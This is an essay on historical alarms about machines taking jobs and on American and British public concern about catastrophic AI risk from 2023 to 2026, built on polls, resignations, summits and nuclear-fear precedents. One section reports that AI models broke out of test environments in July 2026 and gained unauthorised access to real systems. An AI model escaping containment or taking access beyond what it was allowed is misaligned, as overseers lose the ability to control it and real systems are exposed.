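Economists argued about machinery for much of the first half of the nineteenth century. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the debate ended when nobody could deny that living standards were rising. They argue from the evidence that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Machines could do only a few kinds of work, they needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and inventors created products and trades that no economist of the time had imagined. But many estimates suggest that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

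Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, dispute the claim about unemployment. Hand spinning employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770. Machines wiped it out, few other jobs replaced it, and the losses lasted at least into the 1830s. Many historians overlooked this because the spinners were women working at home. When British bootmaking mechanised in the nineteenth century, it lost about 150,000 jobs and gained 142,000, but the new jobs did not go to the old bootmakers.

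Part of the disagreement is about definitions, as Schneider and Vipond acknowledge. Bootmaking lost a net 8,000 jobs, hardly enough to affect a national unemployment rate, but a whole generation of craftsmen lost its trade. The rates in the table don't show this kind of loss. They also leave out anyone who stops looking for work, as many women did, according to Lebergott, when they lost their jobs after the Second World War. An alarm that looks exaggerated in the national figures may have been accurate in one town or trade.

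Schneider and Vipond also question which past events are worth comparing with the present. They argue that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the previous fifty years could not have foreseen the next hundred. They think the First Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent of the right size, because its machines replaced human muscle and dexterity much as AI developers now hope to replace human thinking. On that view, all six finished alarms in the table are too small to be a guide. But choosing the larger precedent assumes that AI will have effects on that scale, which is disputed.

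Mokyr and colleagues noted in 2015 that the early machines could not reason, compute or read, and found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. They still thought permanent mass unemployment very unlikely. Computers can now reason, compute and read, which weakens the part of their reassurance that rested on the limits of machines. Their other argument, that new products will bring new work, is unaffected unless machines also do most of that work.

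### Six finished cases

These comparisons have little statistical weight, because a pattern that holds in five of the six finished cases is weak evidence when somebody has tried several patterns. An explanation that had nothing to do with the alarms, and had a 50 percent chance of matching each case, would match at least five of the six 11 percent of the time. If somebody tried five such explanations, there would be a 44 percent chance that at least one of them matched five or more cases.

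The cases are not independent either. James Boggs signed the Triple Revolution memorandum after making a similar argument in a book. Robert Heilbroner also signed it and later wrote the foreword to Rifkin's book. Brynjolfsson wrote influential work during both of the last two alarms. The periods were also chosen in hindsight. Someone who started with the fears of 1950 or the factory losses of 2001, and asked why they caused no alarm about machines, would have a different list of cases and might find different causes.

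This history is mostly American. Britain's alarm of 1978 and the French debate of the late 1990s each followed a different course. Schneider and Vipond complain that most research on the future of work looks at single countries, and the record of these alarms has the same limitation.

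## 2023 to 2026: public concern about advanced AI risk

Since 2023, people have also worried that highly capable AI will cause a catastrophe because people lose control of it or somebody misuses it. This worry spread after the release of ChatGPT, as the alarm about jobs did, but different events have set it off. It is better measured than most job alarms because a pollster has asked Americans the same question about it since April 2023.

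### The letters of 2023 and the first summit

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's first model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no laboratory paused.

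In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind these models, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people in Britain who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had tracked there for six years.

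Governments responded within months. At the end of October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models. In early November, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models.

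The summit filled front pages but did not change what most people first associated with AI. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, 18 percent of Britons that week said AI first made them think of risks to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. These figures were essentially the same as when YouGov had last asked.

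### From safety to investment

The next warnings made less impression. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling future systems, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) thinks that much of the public saw this as another episode in a boardroom drama, because OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman six months earlier.

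By February 2025 official emphasis had moved away from safety. The French government called its summit in Paris the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name.

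Politics and competition explain the change better than the scientific debate does. Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had just made Western governments more afraid of falling behind. Nobody had refuted the warnings. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, had come out less than two weeks before the summit and described loss of control as a risk on which experts disagreed.

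Scientists and campaigners kept up their warnings. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public wanted it. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter cryptic and full of poetry. That month Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

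Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI covered unemployment, autonomous weapons and misinformation but did not mention human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* pointed out. A Vatican document of January 2025 had discussed that threat.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. PBS reported that both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. That month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

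On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes him putting the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent and admitting that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

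Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million in two days. Views on X can include people who scrolled past, so they are a poor count of readers, but that doesn't explain a difference of nearly twentyfold. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty.

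Lichtenberg asks why this warning spread so much further than earlier, nearly identical ones. One answer is that Americans had become hostile to the industry. A majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby. Many of them were worried about electricity bills, which have nothing to do with extinction, but people who already distrusted AI companies had less reason to dismiss a warning from inside one.

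Lichtenberg's other answer is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. As in Shiller's epidemic model, a true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. The July escapes probably mattered too, because they had given the public a concrete example of a model getting out of control. Nobody could point to one when Hinton left Google.

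By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio published an appeal urging employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. The best-known warnings of 2023 had come from professors and chief executives who asked governments to act, but those of 2026 came mainly from employees and former employees, and many were directed at the companies themselves.

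### The same question since 2023

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov 2023). It asked the question again that November, a few weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. The table also includes figures from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), and one from late 2024 that the trade site MarketingProfs published.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | What had happened |
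|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46 percent | The pause letter |
| November 2023 | 43 percent | The Bletchley Park summit |
| November to December 2024 | 36 percent | No comparable event |
| March 2025 | 37 percent | The Paris summit |
| June 2025 | 43 percent | Warnings about office jobs |
| April 2026 | 45 percent | Sharma's resignation |

The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference between two of them is likely to be real only if it exceeds 5 points. The fall to 36 percent and the recovery to 45 percent were both larger than that. Concern therefore fell between the peaks of attention, but only by about a fifth, and it had returned to its 2023 level before the July escapes and Coxon's resignation.

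Public concern about AI risk recovered in the spring of 2025, just after governments had turned away from the subject, so the public was not following official opinion. No letter or summit about extinction preceded the recovery. Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs was in the news a month before the June poll and may have made people more worried about AI in general.

YouGov's question has a weakness. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be "very concerned" about it because it would be so terrible, so the answers do not show how likely people think it is. Other pollsters have asked about the likelihood, and got very different results:

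- In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, in a YouGov poll for Yahoo described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
- In June 2026, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, published by the magazine The Argument.

Concern is unlikely to have halved in eight months while YouGov's series was rising. The questions and samples differed, and the 26-point gap between these polls is much larger than any change in the answers to the repeated question. The same caution applies to the polls taken after Coxon's resignation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported fear among 63 percent, while on the same day The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy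 humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. At the end of September, 73 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they were concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, a wording that is easy to agree with.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides better evidence that concern rose in September. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. The risk was becoming a partisan issue. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) likewise found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very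 serious.

### Extinction beside jobs and other worries

People who say they are worried about extinction seldom treat it as a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. About 2 percent both expected extinction and named AI, so roughly two-thirds of those who named it must have had other reasons. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. The poll ended on 3 June, before the escapes and Coxon's resignation, so it may understate how much voters cared by the end of the year.

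More people worry about job losses and everyday harms from AI than about human extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 76 percent were concerned about AI replacing jobs and 45 percent about the end of the human race. The gap was proportionally wider for strong concern, with 63 percent very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 45 percent about jobs and 18 percent about extinction. In another YouGov survey early in 2026, 84 percent worried about technology's effect on misinformation, while 41 percent worried that some technology would end humanity.

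Americans also rank AI below older threats to human survival. When YouGov (2025) asked them in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, they most often chose nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent). In April 2023, at the height of the first wave, YouGov had found that at least four other possible causes worried more people than AI did.

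When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Headlines about extinction mostly concern the second danger. But the 52 percent includes people worried about advanced AI risk, because someone using AI to make a biological weapon would also be a catastrophe.

### Are the warnings publicity?

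Some critics think that AI companies' warnings of extinction, like their warnings about jobs, serve the companies' own interests by raising their valuations and inviting rules that would favour the firms already in the lead. Axios reporters Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) summarise this charge in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. They answer that they had spoken to dozens of insiders over several months, and that these people sounded increasingly frightened.

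The charge of financial self-interest does not fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hinton had also left his employer, and Bengio works at a university. The charge is more plausible for chief executives, who have signed warnings while raising money and speeding up development. Their motives also differ from those of their staff, many of whom signed the July letter asking for help to slow down.

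If the warnings are meant as advertising, they have not made AI companies popular. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted to require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Critics could reply that large companies want such standards because small rivals would struggle to meet them.

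The investor Azeem Azhar wrote, as SiliconANGLE reported, that if Anthropic really believed its technology might kill everyone, it should list the risk in the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. A company can exaggerate on social media with few consequences, but it may face lawsuits over what it tells investors. However, lawyers fill these documents with every conceivable risk, because investors can sue over a danger the company left out but not easily over one that never materialised. Listing the risk would therefore prove little about what Anthropic believed, though omitting it would have been damaging.

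### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

A second objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of language models raised this objection within days of the March 2023 letter, which they thought ignored exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. During the Bletchley Park summit, Britain's Trades Union Congress warned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, not to lose sight of "here and now" threats to jobs. After Coxon resigned, Lance Ulanoff argued in TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* that extinction had "monopolized public discourse" at the expense of jobs.

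Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, they showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms, or as beneficial, and then asked about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern in every group.

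Polls, like the experiments, suggest that concern about extinction does not displace concern about other AI risks. Between March and June 2025, as concern about extinction rose from 37 to 43 percent, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45 to 50 percent. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026, although warnings of extinction were widely reported in between. Expectations that AI will reduce the number of jobs have also risen since 2025.

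But the experiments measured what individuals felt shortly after reading a few headlines. The critics were at least as concerned about newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, which are limited. The Paris summit is a partial test for governments, because officials there stopped emphasising catastrophe. Present harms gained some ground, since the closing statement covered work, energy use and access to AI, but governments did not turn mainly to bias or jobs. The largest announcements were about investment, and the American government, which had the most influence over AI companies, refused to sign the statement.

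### What the concern had left behind by December 2026

The testing institutes survived the change of emphasis under new names. Like the pensions and employment statistics of the 1930s, they were useful for reasons that did not depend on the original fear. A government that doubts AI will cause extinction still wants to know whether a model can break into its computers. The International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley Park summit commissioned, has had a second edition.

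Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the alarm, and later added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December.

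Companies have mostly made voluntary promises, which they can rewrite. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and its main rivals followed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. Three years after Anthropic adopted its policy, Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan for superintelligence.

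Soon after Coxon's resignation, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, reported in its newsletter on a new dialogue about AI between the United States and China, an accord between six AI companies and the White House, and November midterm elections that favoured candidates who backed regulation. By late November it was also covering lawsuits over loss of control.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer, before Coxon resigned, using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents about safety incidents. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

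## Whether the job alarms predict how long concern about AI risk will last

Marie Boran's column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) appeared on an Irish technology site ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It predicts that in thirty years somebody will write about the "Great AI Panic of the 2020s" much as people now write about grey goo, the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume the living world. In November, Schlott's Cato Institute commentary *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026) called history a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented. According to algon33's *The Doomers Were Right*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee.

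There is a serious argument behind the lists of old scares. People can see what a new machine takes over but not yet what it will make possible, so they tend to overestimate the harm. *Can Computers Create Art?* (Hertzmann, 2018) gives the example of photography, which largely wiped out silhouette portraits and souvenir etchings but also pushed painters towards new styles and became an art itself. Disney's animators later feared that computers would take their jobs, yet computer animation turned out to need a great deal of work from skilled animators. Fear also tends to follow media coverage. Boran cites George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who reported in 1999 that the volume of coverage predicted public fear better than the actual risk did. Americans have become alarmed about machines six times since 1928 and calmed down each time, so anyone who expects the fear of advanced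 AI to last should explain what makes it different.

This argument could support the conclusion that newspapers will lose interest in AI risk, that people will stop telling pollsters they worry about it, or that the danger is not real. Writers who argue from history often fail to separate these conclusions. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) calls the reaction to AI a "technopanic", which it defines as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. That definition would also cover a fully justified reaction.

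### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating how likely something is to happen again. If it has happened s times in n trials, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The rule treats every possible probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of seeing four alarms fade out of four is p⁴, so the estimate for the fifth is the average of p, weighted by p⁴:

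∫₀¹ p × p⁴ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ p⁴ dp = (1/6) ÷ (1/5) = 5/6

If four out of four past alarms faded, the next one therefore has an 83 percent chance of fading. The count is four if we treat the two alarms of the 1930s as one and combine the microchip and downsizing scares. Counting all six finished alarms separately gives 7/8, or 88 percent. Other ways of counting give quite different results.

| What counts as a success | Record | Estimate for the next alarm |
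|---|---|---|
| The alarm faded | 6 of 6 | 88 percent |
| The alarm faded, with neighbouring alarms joined | 4 of 4 | 83 percent |
| The alarm faded within ten years | 5 of 6 | 75 percent |
| The alarm faded within seven years | 3 of 6 | 50 percent |
| Another alarm about machines followed | 6 of 6 | 88 percent |

The perfect record in the first row means little, because historians can date an alarm's end only after it has ended, which is why the count omits the present alarm about jobs. Almost every alarm fades eventually, so it is more useful to ask how long one lasts. The six finished alarms lasted between 5 and 11 years, with a median of seven and a half. If concern about AI risk, which spread in the spring of 2023, followed the same pattern, it would end between 2028 and 2034, most likely around 2030. But the start and end dates of the alarms are matters of judgement, and shifting each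 by a year or two would move the forecast by as much.

The last row of the table matters as much as the first, because after each of the six alarms ended, another began within 14 years. In the United States, where the microchip scare was mild, alarm was loudest in 1940, 1964, 1996 and 2016, two to three decades apart. Anyone who uses the rule to predict that concern about AI risk will fade should also expect it to return.

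Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but some people spread several of the alarms and reused each other's arguments. If the six cases contain only as much information as two independent ones, the estimate falls to 3/4.

### Which past fears to count

The choice of cases matters more than the arithmetic. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until these had hurt many people. He says that anyone arguing from needless panics would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, which nobody has done. Finding one mistaken fear shows only that mistaken fears exist. He admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the possibility of nuclear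 chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

The alarms about jobs are a better sample than a list of embarrassing predictions because they were chosen by subject rather than by outcome. But they were about unemployment, not control of AI. An investment newsletter, Schiff Sovereign's *The Luddites Were Wrong in 1811*, argues that overall employment rose after every major technological advance. Even if that is true, it is not evidence about whether people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

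The fear of losing control has its own history, which *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces to a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Butler thought that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly at first, because they would need people to feed and repair them, but he also imagined a time when machines could reproduce by themselves. George Eliot, E. M. Forster, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek and, from the 1920s, American science fiction magazines took up similar ideas. The fear has recurred for over 150 years, but mostly in fiction, so there is no earlier mass alarm whose length one could measure.

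Grey goo is also a poor guide because nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines it involves. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded that the scenario was too far in the future to concern regulators. Companies are building advanced AI and spending heavily to make it more capable, so grey goo would be a good precedent only if those efforts fail.

The scientists who designed the atomic bomb raised the alarm about their own work. After 1945, according to Meyer's *How to Save the World*, they formed organisations, lobbied politicians and tried to educate the public. Boran concedes that AI's makers are now the loudest to raise the alarm, but is wrong to call this "a genuinely new development". Nuclear weapons are therefore a closer comparison for AI risk than automatic looms or cash registers. People feared the end of civilisation more than the loss of their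 jobs, experts disagreed about how likely it was, and rival governments competed to build the weapons.

### Fear of nuclear war

The first wave of nuclear fear after Hiroshima lasted only a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union overtook it. A larger wave came with the hydrogen bomb. American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, and in 1959 radioactive strontium-90 began to turn up in wheat and milk. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that when Gallup asked Americans around 1961 whether fear of nuclear war or fallout had affected their outlook, 30 percent described a general dread.

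In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Public interest collapsed within months. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The figures below for 1959 to 1969 come from Boyer's history of the decline, *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), and those for 1983 and 1989 come from *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993).

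| Year | What Americans told pollsters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | War, especially nuclear war, is the most urgent problem | 64 percent |
| 1965 | The same | 16 percent |
| 1969 | Nuclear war is one of the two or three most important problems | 2 percent |
| 1983 | The chance of a world war within ten years is at least 50 percent | 52 percent |
| 1989 | The same | 29 percent |

The first three rows roughly measure attention, which almost vanished within ten years. The last two are closer to a measure of concern.

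The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five before it, and engineers learned to fit up to 16 separately aimed warheads on one missile. Boyer allows that the calm had some rational basis, because the Soviet Union and the United States were getting on better after 1963 and war was less likely, though it would have been more destructive.

Boyer gives five reasons for the decline. The treaties looked like progress, even though they did not stop the arms race, and they gave many people who already wanted to stop thinking about the subject a reason to do so. Tests moved underground and the civil defence drills stopped, so ordinary people no longer saw signs of the danger. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders. Nuclear strategy was left to a few specialists, who explained that the weapons existed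 to prevent their own use. Finally, the Vietnam War came to dominate the news and the protest movement. In 1966 the board of SANE, the largest campaign against nuclear testing, put disarmament ninth on an agenda that was otherwise about the war. In 1969 the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for people deadening their feelings about a threat too terrible to face. Boyer did not accept this as a full explanation. People might numb themselves at any time, so numbing cannot explain why they worried in 1959 and not in 1969. The same objection applies to CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, which blames hysteria about AI partly on competition for attention and a taste for apocalypse. Both existed throughout 2024, when the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was lower than in 2023 or 2026.

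Nuclear fear came back in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, renewed hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed campaigners for other work. By 1980 American groups were uniting behind a proposal that both countries freeze their arsenals. At the end of 1983 just over half of Americans thought there was at least an even chance of another world war within ten years. By 1989, after Ronald Reagan had resumed arms talks and relations with Mikhail Gorbachev's government had improved, that share had fallen to 29 percent.

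Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* compares the long period of public indifference after the freeze campaign to the one after 1963. Fear of war has since risen again. In a February 2026 POLITICO poll, people in the United States, Canada, Britain and France thought a third world war was more likely than not within five years. Ross (2026) reports in *Western countries see World War III coming* that the share who expected one had risen sharply in less than a year.

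Nuclear fear therefore returned after about 15 years of low attention, much as alarms about jobs have done. People's opinions changed less than the headlines did. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies from 1945 onwards. She reported that people said they were afraid when asked but seldom thought about nuclear war, and that most of their beliefs had barely changed in four decades. She likened the typical American to a friend with cancer who had a one in three chance of dying from it and went on with normal life. Most American voters who expect AI to cause extinction likewise leave it off their list of priorities.

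The fall from 52 to 29 percent, which came after Fiske wrote, shows that concern can also drop if people see a reason for it. Concern can matter even when people rarely mention it. In surveys from 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences between them. They may have had other reasons for saving less, but the link suggests that a fear can influence behaviour long after protests have ended.

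### What could end concern about AI risk

Falling unemployment helped to end several of the alarms about jobs, but it could not do the same for concern about AI risk. Between late 2024 and the spring of 2026, concern that AI would end the human race rose although unemployment was never much above 4 percent. People who feared for their jobs could see employers start hiring again, but nobody publishes a monthly figure that would show a catastrophe had become less likely. Having good jobs might still make people less hostile to AI companies, and so a little less ready to believe the worst about them.

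Another crisis could push AI risk out of the news, as the Vietnam War did with nuclear weapons and the pandemic did with automation. A war is an obvious candidate, since fear of war has risen. It would probably reduce attention to AI risk more than concern about it, and it might not reduce either for long if armies used AI in ways that frightened people.

A discredited spokesman would hurt AI campaigners less than Howard Scott hurt the Technocrats, who depended on him. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Evan Hubinger and Coxon have all given warnings, for different reasons and from different positions, and a scandal about one of them would not silence the rest. A string of failed predictions would do more damage. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction within ten years is hard to disprove, because he thinks survival is possible and perhaps likely. But if 2036 passed without a catastrophe,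 many people would still conclude that he had been wrong.

Pitcher (2026) claims in *AI alarmism is all too human* that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry tries to win back attention and investment by announcing that AI will kill everyone. If so, attention will last as long as the companies find it useful. But that motive does not fit Coxon, and concern was lower at the end of 2024 than in 2023, despite warnings by insiders in May 2024.

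Concern about AI risk is probably most likely to decline if laws or treaties look sufficient. Meyer argues, against Downs, that people stop campaigning when institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it, and don't lose interest merely because they get tired. The 1963 test ban treaty had this effect, giving millions of Americans the sense that the issue was "under control", as Boyer later told Studio C Chicago. Americans seem ready to be reassured about AI in the same way. More than 90 percent think it important for the country to set up guardrails, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

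A law that required independent tests before companies released new models might satisfy many people who worry about AI. But it could leave out models that companies use only internally, much as the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, and the risk would then continue out of public view. Concern fell in the year after the Bletchley Park summit, when governments set up institutes to test AI, but pollsters did not ask people why they had become less worried.

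Familiarity could have a similar effect. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy, warned that time "habituates us to existing conditions". People who use a chatbot every day for recipes and homework may struggle to see it as a threat, just as many people in the 1960s came to think of the atom as a source of electricity. But daily use also shows them how much the systems improve and how often they go wrong.

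New capabilities and incidents could renew the alarm about AI. Meyer finds that nuclear movements revived in response to new weapons such as the hydrogen bomb, newly discovered dangers such as fallout and nuclear winter, and policy failures such as the collapse of arms talks. Missiles took years to develop, while AI companies release new models every few months. AI incidents can also be small enough for people to survive and learn from, like the escapes from test environments in July 2026. Any use of a nuclear weapon in war would have been a catastrophe, so after Hiroshima and Nagasaki the public could learn only from tests and near misses. The frequency of new models and the possibility of smaller incidents are the best reason to expect concern about AI risk to last longer than the alarms about jobs did, or at least to return sooner. This reason is not conclusive, because people can also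 get used to incidents that do no great harm.

Attention to AI risk will therefore probably fall from its level of September 2026, and then rise again after a new model or accident. Concern has been steadier than attention so far. Its drop between 2023 and 2024 was much smaller than the collapse in the share of Americans who called nuclear war the most urgent problem. It could fall further if governments appeared to have the problem under control.

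### Fading and the size of the danger

How long concern about AI risk lasts would not show whether the danger is real. Meyer writes that an issue's visibility "bears no necessary relationship to its urgency or importance". After 1963, for example, Americans stopped talking about nuclear weapons while the United States and the Soviet Union were building more powerful ones.

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence against a risk that was never more than moderately likely in any one period, so people were not necessarily right to stop worrying about nuclear war just because it never came. Suppose a person thinks AI is equally likely to pose no risk or a 10 percent risk of catastrophe within ten years, which is slightly below Hubinger's estimate. Ten years without a catastrophe are certain if there is no risk and 90 percent likely if there is. After them, the person should still think it 47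 percent likely (0.45 / 0.95) that the risk is real, down from 50 percent. Quiet years would be stronger evidence against the risk if people had been using far more capable systems throughout them and nothing had gone wrong.

Forecasts of mass unemployment are easier to test than forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because job losses build up gradually and statisticians can count them. Five years of employment figures were enough to show that Jeremy Rifkin's forecast was wrong. An AI catastrophe might come with few earlier losses to count.

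People sometimes stop worrying for a good reason. The unemployment figures for 1965 were evidence against the warning from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution. Comparable evidence about AI would be proof that developers can reliably control systems more capable than themselves, or a long halt in AI progress. Either would be a good reason to worry less, even if the public stayed frightened. A loss of public interest alone would not reduce the danger.
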